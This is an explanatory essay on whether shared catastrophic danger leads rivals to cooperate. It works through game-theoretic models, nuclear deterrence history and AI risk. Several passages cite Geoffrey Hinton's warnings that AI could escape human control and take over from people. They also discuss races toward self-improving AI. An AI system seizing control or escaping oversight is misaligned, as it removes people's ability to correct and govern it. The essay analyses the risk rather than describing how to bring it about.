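# Does Shared Danger Produce Cooperation? Mutual Destruction, Common Catastrophe and the Failure to Agree

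## The claim that shared danger brings cooperation, and the games used to test it

Rivals share a danger when one catastrophe would harm all of them, whichever of them set it off. That harm is the common loss. For forty years the standard example was a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Climate change is another example, and some people also include an artificial intelligence that escapes human control.

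Many people expect the threat of a large common loss to make enemies cooperate, since none of them wants to suffer it. Researchers usually test this expectation with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers at RAND, an American institute that worked for the military, first studied the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, for what it implied about the nuclear arms race, according to an essay on disarmament in E-International Relations.

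### Who has made the claim

The philosopher Bertrand Russell presented an early version of this claim to the British public in December 1954, in a radio talk on the hydrogen bomb. In his notes for the talk, printed in *Man's Peril, 1954–55* (2019), he resolved to say only what should appeal equally to everyone. He wrote that the question was now whether there should be any human beings, rather than who would dominate. The following year he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto with other scientists, while both superpowers were building bombs that could be a thousand or more times as powerful as those dropped on Japan. Arms Control Wonk's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* reprints the central passage, in which the signatories wrote that all are equally in peril and that, if people understand the peril, "there is hope that they may collectively avert it".

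That sentence is cautious, offering hope only on a condition. Russell also saw an obstacle, since his notes list a "dilemma" in which one side is reasonable and the other is not.

Around 1960 a group of American strategists, including Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, developed this idea into a theory of arms control. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis wrote that their "fundamental postulate" was that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy. Both sides can lose a war, even if perhaps only one can win it, in the sense that both would have preferred some other outcome to fighting. This was a surprising claim in the late 1950s, when most people thought the conflict between the superpowers lay in their military policies and expected any common interests to lie elsewhere.

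The best-known recent advocate of this claim is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and who thinks that AI may take over from people. In a CNN interview reported in BigDATAwire's *AI Threat Like Nuclear Weapons, Hinton Says* (2023), he compared the danger to nuclear war, in which "we all lose", and concluded that countries facing the same danger should be able to agree. Two years later he made the point more generally, telling Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, that "people cooperate when interests are aligned." Every country wants to prevent a takeover, he said, so any country that found a way would gladly share it.

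The strongest version of the argument does not require goodwill between the rivals. Suppose that a catastrophe would harm each party more than the rivalry could ever benefit it, and that every party knows this and knows that the others know it. Each can then rely on the others' wish to survive, which is far safer than relying on their friendship. Governments that follow their interests will therefore act together to prevent the catastrophe, however much they quarrel over everything else.

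Yet in the same 2023 interview, Hinton said he had not signed a petition to halt AI research because people in China would continue if people in America stopped, and checking would be very hard. He expected agreement and ruled out a halt within a few minutes. The two remarks are consistent only if "agreement" means something less than stopping the dangerous activity, and much of the dispute over shared danger comes from not defining that word.

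### Three things that "cooperation" can mean

The weakest kind of cooperation is non-attack, in which each side refrains from striking the other, and it requires no negotiation. The United States and the Soviet Union managed it throughout the Cold War. Jervis remarked in 1991 that more than a quarter of a century had passed since their last major crisis, longer than the main rivals had stayed at peace in most of the era before nuclear weapons. Yet the two countries agreed on very little for much of the Cold War. No treaty capped their missiles until 1972, and their arsenals kept growing afterwards.

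A limited agreement is a negotiated rule on part of the danger, such as a test ban or a ceiling on missiles. At their last meeting, in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told PBS that this seemingly obvious rule took nearly a year to negotiate, even though he considered it relatively easy to agree on. The agreement did not remove any warheads or limit AI development.

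Joint prevention requires much more, because the parties must together remove the danger or reduce it to a level they have agreed is safe. The United States considered one such plan in 1946, for international control of atomic energy, which Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, had approved. According to Arms Control Wonk, the plan was put forward and quickly dropped. The danger it was meant to remove then grew for decades, and the superpowers lived with it by not attacking each other. Joint prevention does sometimes happen, and the treaty under which states phased out ozone-destroying chemicals comes close to being an example.

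The distinction matters most when someone applies a lesson from one danger to another. If the catastrophe is an attack, the parties avoid it for as long as they refrain from attacking. But if it would come from something each party does on its own territory for its own benefit, such as burning coal or building a risky machine, they can cause it while at peace. The survival of the Cold War rivals is therefore good evidence that fear can restrain a first strike, but much weaker evidence that fear will lead anyone to give up a profitable activity.

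### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A game in this sense has players, a set of choices for each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values that outcome, taking into account everything the player cares about, which may include fear, pride and concern for others. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give the player a higher payoff, given what the other player does. When both players' strategies are best responses to each other, they form a Nash equilibrium, which Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, calls the basic solution concept of game theory. Neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy in an equilibrium, but the outcome may still be bad for both.

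A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. A player who has one does not need to guess what the other will do.

The three tables below use the payoffs from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, with the choices relabelled for two rival states, A and B. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's payoff comes first in each cell.

### The prisoner's dilemma

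| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by arming. If B arms, A gets 1 by restraint and 2 by arming. Arming is dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to arm. That equilibrium is the mutual disaster, an arms race that leaves both states poorer and in more danger than if neither had armed. Arming is still the better choice for each state even if both understand the whole table and know that the other does too.

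According to the essay in E-International Relations, an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each state prefers to have more weapons than the other, is terrified of having fewer, and would rather both were lightly armed than both heavily armed. The MIT lecture obscures the first condition when it explains the Cold War build-up as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither side could be sure that the other was not building. In a true prisoner's dilemma, certainty would not help, because a state that knew its rival had stopped would still want to keep building to get ahead.

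An authority above the players can encourage cooperation by punishing defection, which changes the payoffs. Players who meet repeatedly can also encourage it by answering restraint with restraint and defection with defection, a strategy called tit-for-tat. This can work for annual arms budgets, but it offers little help with a single decision that might end the game, since there would be no later round in which to answer it.

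### The stag hunt

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag without his partner goes hungry. The only change from the previous table is that each state now prefers mutual restraint to getting ahead. Arming is no longer dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both restrain themselves and one in which both arm.

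Mutual disaster is again the cell with 2 for each, but here the players reach it because each doubts the other. If we treat the ranks as amounts and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. Two states that both want peace, but each see a 40 per cent chance that the other will restrain itself, will therefore both arm, and each will then take the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

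In Schelling's "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", a peaceful state may attack because it believes it will otherwise be attacked. This can happen when striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely. Jervis accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many actual wars. He finds it hard to name a single war that both sides, immediately after it started, would have called off by returning to the old terms. States have mostly fought over things they wanted, so this fear can lead to disaster, but probably less often than the early theory of arms control implied.

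In theory, raising the stag hunt's payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 6 should encourage cooperation, because A then needs to see only a one-in-four chance that B will show restraint. But the essay in E-International Relations cites experiments in which raising the reward for joint success did not by itself bring players to cooperate. They responded to what they stood to lose by cooperating alone, which here is the difference between 2 and 1. Appealing to how much everybody would gain from safety does not change that difference.

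### Chicken

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A stands firm** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A crash is the worst outcome for both players. In the other two games, each state ranked being the only one to hold back as even worse than mutual disaster. Chicken therefore best fits the idea of a catastrophe that nobody could want, and one might expect it to be the safest of the three.

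The game has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, and in both, one side yields while the other stands firm. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because a player who is sure that the other will yield does better by standing firm. Slantchev notes the same pattern in a simple model of an international crisis, where war never occurs in the two equilibria of this kind because one side submits.

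The players disagree about who should submit. Each wants the equilibrium in which the other submits, and if both stand firm in the hope of getting it, they crash. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each player chooses at random with fixed odds or, equivalently, leaves the rival guessing at those odds. With the payoffs above, again taken as amounts, each stands firm half the time, and neither can do better by changing its own odds. They therefore collide one time in four, even though both are rational and regard the crash as the worst outcome.

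### A common loss and a common interest in acting

In all three tables, both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, so they have a common loss to avoid. But the games have different equilibria, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt. Knowing that two rivals would both suffer from a disaster is therefore not enough to predict what either will do.

The claim that shared danger brings cooperation leaves out what each party gains or loses by its own action. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* illustrates this with national defence, which protects every citizen whether or not that citizen has paid. Each person would most like to pay nothing while others pay, and would least like to pay alone. Although they all want the country defended, not paying is the dominant strategy for each, which is why states collect taxes instead of relying on voluntary contributions.

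The same gap exists for states. Whether restraint is worth the sacrifice to a government depends partly on whether that government is pivotal, meaning that its restraint changes the chance of catastrophe. If a rival will cause the disaster anyway, a state that holds back makes the sacrifice and still suffers the common loss.

This makes Hinton's forecast more plausible than his critics might allow, though the forecast is also narrower than it sounds. At a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he called for international institutes to work on making AI benevolent. A country that shares a method for keeping AI under control protects itself by making an AI takeover abroad less likely. If it gives up little by sharing, then sharing may be its best choice whatever others do, and countries have a common interest in the action as well as the outcome.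 The case is weaker if the method also helps a rival build stronger systems. It does not apply to a pause, where the whole difficulty is what a country gives up by acting.

### Desirable and predicted

Cooperation is desirable, in the sense used here, when every party would be better off with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is desirable, but rational players who meet only once do not cooperate. Much of what people say about shared danger claims only that cooperation is desirable. According to MIT Sloan, Hinton told an audience that we all "ought to be able to cooperate" against an AI takeover. GZERO Media (2025) reported his view that work on a caring AI might lead to genuine international cooperation. The CBS News headline *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* implies that the two countries have not yet done so. "People cooperate when interests are aligned"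 is a stronger claim, because it predicts what people will do and could turn out to be false.

If shared danger predicts cooperation, rivals who know they face a large common loss should cooperate more often than similar rivals who do not. Anyone making this prediction has to say beforehand which kind of cooperation they mean. Otherwise, every year without a war and every minor accord would count as confirmation. It must also be clear that the parties see the danger as a loss. In a game called deadlock, both sides prefer arming together to disarming together, perhaps because weapons maintain their standing as great powers. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a disarmament conference failed because the delegates were caught in a prisoner's dilemma or because they never wanted to disarm.

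Jervis observes that the early theorists of arms control hoped states would "realize" their common interests in both senses of the word, by understanding them and putting them into practice. The end of the Cold War suggests that states can understand a common interest without acting on it. The superpowers could have destroyed each other under Leonid Brezhnev as surely as under Mikhail Gorbachev, but under Brezhnev they signed only some limited agreements. The great advance in arms control came when the Soviet system liberalised, which Jervis credits more than any new invention or shift in the balance of power. The shared danger may have been necessary for the treaties of the late 1980s, but since it had existed all along, it cannot explain why they came then and not fifteen years earlier.

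## When a common loss changes each side's best choice

A common loss is only the first of five things that have to be true for shared danger to produce cooperation:

1. Every party would lose if the catastrophe happened.
2. Every party knows this, and knows that the others know it.
3. Each party's restraint lowers the risk.
4. That reduction is worth more to the party than what it gives up.
5. Each party expects enough of the others to restrain themselves too.

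Suppose a party would lose *L* in a catastrophe, and that by holding back it gives up *c* and lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*. Restraint is in its interest when *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. For a state that would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and gives up 5 by holding back, this means restraint must cut the probability by more than half a percentage point. If it cuts the probability by only a tenth of a point, the state gives up 5 to reduce its expected loss by 1, and a government that understands the danger perfectly will carry on. A party whose *d* is zero is not pivotal, so a larger *L* does not change its choice.

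### A game of risky action

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) sets out a small game that combines these quantities. The game is about AI systems that design better AI systems, but it fits any risky action that benefits whoever takes it. Two players each decide whether to act. A player who acts gains 1 and adds an expected loss of *r* (the probability of disaster multiplied by the damage) to each player. In the first three rows of the table the risks add up, so each player loses 2*r* if both act. In the bottom row, one player acting is enough to create the whole risk.

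| | Both hold back | One acts (actor, other) | Both act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks add, *r* = 1/4** | 0, 0 | 3/4, −1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | Acting is good for both |
| **Risks add, *r* = 3/4** | 0, 0 | 1/4, −3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **Risks add, *r* = 3/2** | 0, 0 | −1/2, −3/2 | −2, −2 | Each holds back anyway |
| **One actor is enough, *r* = 3/2** | 0, 0 | −1/2, −3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 | Stag hunt |

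When the risks are additive, acting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. Acting is therefore dominant if *r* is below 1, and restraint is dominant if *r* is above 1.

With *r* = 1/4, both players act and each gets 1/2, more than the 0 each would get if both held back. They share a real danger, but the risk is still worth taking for both. So "all would lose" has to mean that all would lose even after counting the gains from the activity. Someone who still objects must either think that *r* is higher or be speaking for people outside the game, who bear the risk and get none of the gain.

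With *r* = 3/4, each act brings the actor a gain of 1 and does 1½ of damage, but the actor bears only half of that damage, or 3/4. Because this is less than the gain, both sides act, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

When *r* = 3/2, the damage a player does to itself by acting exceeds its gain. Each player therefore stops, even without a treaty, trust in the other or concern for what happens to the other. The larger common loss does lead to restraint here, as in the popular argument, but only because it has made acting a net loss for the player who acts.

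Conitzer thinks most people at a meeting on AI safety he attended would put *r* well above 3/2 for self-improving AI. Companies have started to pursue it anyway. They may believe *r* is lower, or the risks may not add up the way this version of the game assumes.

### When one actor is enough

Conitzer therefore tries the opposite assumption, that either every such project ends in disaster or none does, and nobody knows which. A second actor then adds nothing to the risk. With *r* = 3/2, if the rival holds back, a player gets 0 by holding back and −1/2 by acting. If the rival acts, the player gets −3/2 by holding back and −1/2 by acting. This is a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both hold back and another in which both act.

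Increasing the danger never removes the bad equilibrium. If *r* is 1,000 and the rival acts, a player gets −1,000 by holding back and −999 by acting.

A larger *r* does help in another way, by reducing the trust that restraint requires. If *q* is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is the better choice when *q* is greater than 1/*r*. At *r* = 3/2 that probability must be more than two in three, while at *r* = 10 anything above one in ten is enough. Between two parties, fear of a great disaster can therefore make up for much distrust. It does less for a large group. If any one of twenty parties can cause the disaster, each has to consider the chance that all nineteen others will hold back. With *r* = 10 and independent decisions, each of the nineteen must be about 89 per cent likely to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

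Conitzer compares the players to two tenants who both like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Either tenant, living there alone, would leave the candles unlit, but if the neighbour lights candles anyway, going without them gives no protection. He finds it strange that anyone would end up in this position, since not lighting candles seems the natural starting point. He suggests that people get there by habit, as the tenants would if they got used to tiny, harmless candles and kept lighting them as they became large. If that is how rivals come to run a shared risk, they need reassurance about each other more than penalties, and reassurance is usually easier to provide.

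Real risks probably lie between the two versions. If two acts carry independent chances of disaster, two 1 per cent risks combine to 1.99 per cent, almost their sum. Two 90 per cent risks combine to 99 per cent, so the second act adds only 9 points. A player whose rival acts can therefore have less reason to hold back as the danger grows. Suppose each player loses 5 in a disaster and gains 1 by acting. If each act has a 50 per cent chance of causing the disaster, a player whose rival acts still does better by holding back, with an expected payoff of −2.5 rather than −2.75. If each act has a 90 per cent chance, that player does better by acting too, with −3.95 rather than −4.5. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a middle range of risk in which two firms may either race or hold back.

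All these results depend on the *r* that each player believes in. Suppose that one actor is enough to cause the common loss, and that A puts *r* at 1/4 while B puts it at 3/2. A will act. B sees the danger, but if B knows that A doesn't, B does better by acting too. Each party therefore has to know what the others know. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) builds beliefs into a simulation of whether researchers will follow an ethical code. Its payoffs include the risk and damage that people perceive, accurately or not. Cooperation had the best prospects when the perceived risk was high, cooperating meant giving up little and the groups were small.

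### More players, and losses that nobody can influence alone

Suppose *n* players face the game in which risks add up. A player who acts still gains 1 and loses *r* from that act, so acting is dominant whenever *r* is below 1. If everyone acts, each gets 1 − *nr*, which is worse than universal restraint whenever *r* is above 1/*n*. The dilemma therefore arises whenever *r* is between 1/*n* and 1. The lower limit is 1/2 for two players, 1/10 for ten and 1/100 for a hundred. An activity that benefits both players when two pursue it may leave everyone worse off when a hundred do, even though each player's own gain from acting is still 1 − *r*.

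With a hundred players and an *r* of 1/2, if everyone acts, each player gains 1 and has an expected loss of 50. The other 99 players cause 49½ of that loss, which does not affect a player's decision because the player suffers it whether or not they act. A player who stops gives up the gain of 1 to avoid only the remaining 1/2.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) proves that a game's equilibria don't change when we add to a player's payoffs any amount that depends only on what the others do. A player's best choice depends on the differences in payoff between its own options, and the addition leaves those differences the same. It changes only how good or bad the equilibria are. So if others will decide whether a catastrophe happens, a party may dread it and still have no reason to change its own conduct, however large the loss.

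A party may still have an excellent reason to negotiate. In the example, a binding agreement that stopped all hundred players would be worth 49 to each. A large common loss can make an agreement very valuable without making restraint worthwhile for a party acting alone. Every party then has a motive to sign the agreement and break it.

Having more parties can weaken restraint in a second way. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) draws on Schelling's work to describe an act that does a fixed total amount of harm, shared equally among the parties. The more parties there are, the less of that harm the actor bears. If a factory is one of two users of a lake, it suffers half the damage from its own waste, but if there are two hundred users, it suffers one two-hundredth. This dilution applies better to a polluted lake than to human extinction, because a party's own death is no smaller a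 loss when others die too.

A party often cannot tell whether its help will decide the outcome. If a group needs a certain number of helpers to succeed, one member's help matters only when exactly one more is needed. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, calculates how likely this is. In a group of seven that needs four helpers, the probability is never above 31 per cent, so cooperation cannot last if members must give up more than 31 per cent of the value of success in order to help. If the group needs all seven, a member who is sure the other six will help knows that the group will fail otherwise, and will help as long as doing so means giving up less than the full value of success. Requiring more helpers can therefore make cooperation possible where a lower requirement did not. Large groups benefit less from this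 because any one member can so easily make the group fail.

People's expectations of each other can also outweigh the danger. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) model groups in which failure becomes more likely, and helping more expensive, as fewer people help. In their examples, a group of eight needs five helpers. A population in which nobody helped remained stable even at the maximum risk, because one person who starts helping alone cannot save the group. From other starting points, the same population settled into lasting cooperation.

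### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the usual assumption, that a group's safety depends on the total of its members' efforts, with two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule only the smallest effort counts, and under the best-shot rule only the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with the defence of a city, which may depend on the total work that goes into its wall, on the wall's height at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

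Suppose builder A would pay for a 10-metre wall if building alone, and builder B for a 6-metre wall. When their efforts add up, A builds all 10 metres and B builds nothing, because the wall is already higher than B would pay for. When the lowest point determines how well both are protected, neither gains by building higher than the other, so any equal height from 0 to 6 metres is an equilibrium. The limit is 6 because B would not pay for more. When only the highest wall counts, one of them builds a wall and the other builds nothing.

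If the only choice is whether to contribute, the three rules can produce the three games. A sum of efforts gives a prisoner's dilemma when each party gives up more by contributing than it gets back from its own contribution. The weakest-link rule gives a stag hunt. The best-shot rule gives a form of chicken, in which each party wants the other to contribute but would rather do it itself than have nobody do it. Cutting carbon emissions depends on the sum of efforts, while deflecting an asteroid follows the best-shot rule because one successful mission is enough. Conitzer's flammable house follows the weakest-link rule because the less careful tenant determines how safe both tenants are.

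Hirshleifer concluded that groups come closest to the best result under the weakest-link rule, followed by the sum rule and then the best-shot rule. He used this result to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when the survival of a community may depend on everyone doing their duty. The explanation does not require affection, so it could also apply to rivals, provided each can ruin the common defence.

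In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the prediction in the laboratory and strongly confirmed that free riding is least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. But their players moved one after another, which makes cooperation much easier in a weakest-link game. Varian shows that the game then has only one equilibrium, the best one, because whoever moves first can count on the other to match any effort worth matching. Governments that must decide without seeing what their rivals have done lack that advantage.

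Varian finds that reliability under the weakest-link rule falls as more parties with differing costs join, because the party with the highest cost relative to its benefit sets the level for everyone. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, found in experiments that uncertainty about how much effort would be enough did more damage under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, because nobody could make up for one person's low contribution.

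### When a greater threat raises cooperation

Scholars in several fields have proposed that a common enemy makes a group cooperate more, and many of them thought it does so by changing how members feel about one another. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews game theorists' explanations, one of which requires no change of feeling. A threat may make each member more pivotal, meaning that each member's effort becomes more critical to the outcome.

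*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) shows how this could happen. Two neighbours share something worth 10 to each of them, and each can protect one side of it at a cost of 6. A storm hits one side at random and destroys everything if that side is unprotected. Protecting one side saves the 10 half the time, so it is worth 5 to each neighbour but costs 6. Neither does it, although each would gain 4 if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and with *n* neighbours it covers the same range as the game of risky action.

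If the storm is replaced by an enemy who can see the defences and always attacks an unprotected side, a neighbour who drops its guard while the other stays protected loses the whole 10 instead of an average of 5. Protection by both is now an equilibrium, as is protection by neither, and the game is a stag hunt. Cooperation becomes possible because the enemy punishes whoever defects. Storms, accidents and a warming climate do not single out the defector, so wartime alliances may be a poor guide to how rivals will respond to such dangers.

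The effect reverses when protection is cheap. At a cost of 3, each neighbour protects its side against the storm whatever the other does. Against the enemy, protecting one side alone achieves nothing, so both neighbours may end up doing nothing. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of adjoining houses, where one owner might install a cheap fire alarm against accidents but see no point in being the only one to install it against an arsonist. In *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016) later specify that the enemy makes a difference only if the defenders set up their defences first and visibly, and if the enemy cannot commit to attacking at random.

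De Jaegher (2019), in *Adversity and cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, asks what happens as a threat or task grows. He assumes that one party then achieves less alone and a second adds more by joining, as when hunters go after larger prey. Suppose a successful hunt is worth 10 to each of two hunters. With small prey, each hunter contributes 5 of that 10. With large prey, the first contributes 1 and the second 9. If hunting costs each hunter 6, neither hunts small prey, but both may hunt large prey. He calls this change the common-enemy effect. If hunting costs 3, each hunts small prey whatever the other does, but hunts large prey only if the other does too. He calls this the deterrence effect, because the greater challenge makes cooperation uncertain.

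These results reverse when one party has much more at stake. Suppose the strong party gets nine tenths of the benefit and hunting costs each party 6. With small prey, the strong party gains 9 by hunting alone, so it hunts while the weak party rides free. If the prey grows until a lone hunter achieves only a fifth of the full result, the strong party would gain just 3.6 by hunting alone, so nobody hunts. If hunting costs only 1.5, the strong party hunts whether the prey is small or large. The larger prey raises the weak party's gain from joining in from 1 to 1.6, so the weak party now hunts too.

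An older theory, by the biologists Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin, gives more reason to expect cooperation. As De Jaegher and Hoyer summarise it, a harsher environment raises the return on helping whether or not the other party helps, so in a harsh enough environment joint action is the only equilibrium. The two theories differ on whether one party's effort alone achieves more or less as the danger grows. Vaccination fits the older theory, since a deadlier disease makes a person's own vaccination more valuable even if nobody else is vaccinated. The newer theory is more plausible for a flood wall, because one household's sandbags do less against higher water.

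Surveys give little support to the idea that hardship in general brings people together. *Environmental adversity is associated with lower investment in collective actions* (Lettinga, Jacquet and colleagues, 2020) used two large surveys of people's values, one European and one worldwide, and found that people who had faced more adversity put less into collective action. The researchers attribute this to a preference for immediate over later benefits. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns hard living conditions more than a single disaster that threatens everyone.

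Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page (2021) got a more favourable result in *Dying to cooperate*, which simulates foragers playing a stag hunt. Only the cooperative types survived the harshest environments, and they did better almost everywhere once they could tell one another what they meant to hunt. Part of that success came from selection, because the harsh environment killed the foragers who did not cooperate. Rivals facing one final catastrophe have to cooperate before it comes, and no earlier round will have removed those who refuse.

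## Does assured retaliation prevent attack? Theory and laboratory evidence

If retaliation is certain, a government that orders a nuclear first strike destroys its own country along with its rival's. Holding back then protects a state whatever it thinks of the other side. Nuclear attack is therefore the easiest case for the claim that shared danger produces cooperation, as long as "cooperation" means only not attacking. Even here, the prospect of a large common loss prevents attack only if the victim could retaliate after the first strike and the attacker believes that it would.

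### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Two nuclear powers face the same problem if striking first gives a large advantage.

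Suppose two states, A and B, keep their bombers on open airfields. Peace is worth 0 to each. A state that strikes first destroys most of the other's bombers on the ground and loses only 10, while the state it attacks loses 100. If both attack at once, each loses 60. The table gives A's payoffs, and its last row covers the case in which both states have forces that can survive a first strike.

| | B waits | B attacks |
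|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | −100 |
| **A attacks, vulnerable forces** | −10 | −60 |
| **A attacks, second-strike forces on both sides** | −95 | −98 |

Suppose A thinks B will attack with probability *q*. When forces are vulnerable, A expects to lose 100*q* by waiting and 10 + 50*q* by attacking, so attacking is better once *q* is above 20 per cent. Neither state wants a war, since even a perfect first strike leaves it worse off than peace. Yet a state that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of attack expects to lose 30 by waiting and only 25 by attacking.

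Schelling's general rule is that a state should compare what it loses by attacking a rival that would not have attacked with what it loses by waiting for a rival that does attack. In the example, the first loss is 10 and the second is 40, the difference between 100 and 60. Odds of 10 to 40 are a probability of one in five, so the state does better to attack if the chance that its rival will attack is higher than one in five.

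In a 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling asked whether such fears could feed on each other between players who calculate, with each round of "he thinks we think" adding to the danger. He found that in the simplest case they do not, and that fear either leaves the danger unchanged or makes war certain. Suppose everyone knows that each state has a 10 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or error. That is below 20 per cent, so neither has grounds to strike in self-defence. Each can work this out about the other, so worrying about the other's worries adds nothing. But if B's chance of such an attack is 25 per cent, A will strike, and B, who can foresee this, will strike too.

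The spiral does appear if fear makes people nervous and nervousness makes them more likely to shoot. Schelling also found a version in warning systems that doesn't depend on nervousness. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, any rule that reduces the chance of one mistake raises the chance of the other. A state that thinks an attack is more likely will act on weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by accident, which gives its rival a reason to act on weaker evidence too.

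The result is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state, by protecting itself, makes the war they both fear more likely, though both would be safer if both waited for better evidence. Two evenly matched sides might even prefer to have no warning systems at all. Schelling saw that an agreement to wait would be hard to enforce, because neither side can inspect how long the other's commanders would wait before firing.

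### Forces that survive the first blow

Now suppose both states put missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. A state that strikes first will lose 95, because the victim's submarines will fire back, and if both attack at once, each will lose 98. A state that is struck first still loses 100, because retaliating does not undo the damage. A's expected loss from attacking is now 95 + 3*q*, so attacking is better than waiting only when *q* is above 95/97, or about 98 per cent.

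Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Each side has a second-strike capability, so an attack by either ruins both. In the example, a state that attacks a peaceful rival by mistake now loses 95 instead of 10. If the rival does attack, a state that waited now loses only 2 more than if it had attacked too, down from 40 more. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a state that is certain of being attacked loses slightly less by attacking too, but hardly any government could ever be that certain.

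A state with secure forces can also risk doubting its own alarms. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) recall the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose early-warning system showed five American missiles in 1983. He decided that the alarm was false and did not pass it on. He later said that he had guessed. A government that knows its submarines will survive can wait to find out whether such a guess is right. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a December 1960 magazine article, Schelling asked for forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever the warning lights flashed.

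Having nuclear weapons is therefore not the same as being able to retaliate. In the late 1950s many prominent people, including Winston Churchill and Raymond Aron, believed that a general war could only end in the destruction of both sides. Those who held this view often cited the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter questioned the view in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which Schelling recommended to anyone who was sure that American forces were safe. Schelling himself compared the two sides to gunfighters in the Old West. Either man could kill the other, but nothing ensured that both would die, so the faster man had every reason to shoot. He added that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

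This reasoning leads to some odd conclusions about disarmament. Schelling counted a missile that can only kill people as defensive because, unlike one that can destroy other missiles, it doesn't tempt its owner to use it first. A state may also want its rival's forces to be safe. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, where if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

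When both sides have second-strike forces, restraint benefits each state more directly than it does in most other shared dangers, because each state's own choice has an unusually large effect on whether it is destroyed. By not attacking, a state lowers the probability of its own destruction from near certainty to the chance that its rival will attack anyway, and it gives up only a victory that would have been worth little.

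### Why retaliate once deterrence has failed?

This assumes that the submarines would fire. Once an attack has destroyed the victim's cities, retaliation cannot bring them back, and it would kill millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack. It might also provoke a further attack on whatever is left. A government that looks only at consequences would therefore have no reason to carry out its threat. If the attacker foresees this, it no longer expects to lose 95 by striking first.

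Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of deterrence, argued in 1959 that the enemy must expect a country under attack to be vindictive and irrational. Schelling likewise wrote that seeming cool-headed and fully in control does not always help. He also developed the idea of a threat that leaves something to chance, in which a state need only create a risk of war, without choosing war outright.

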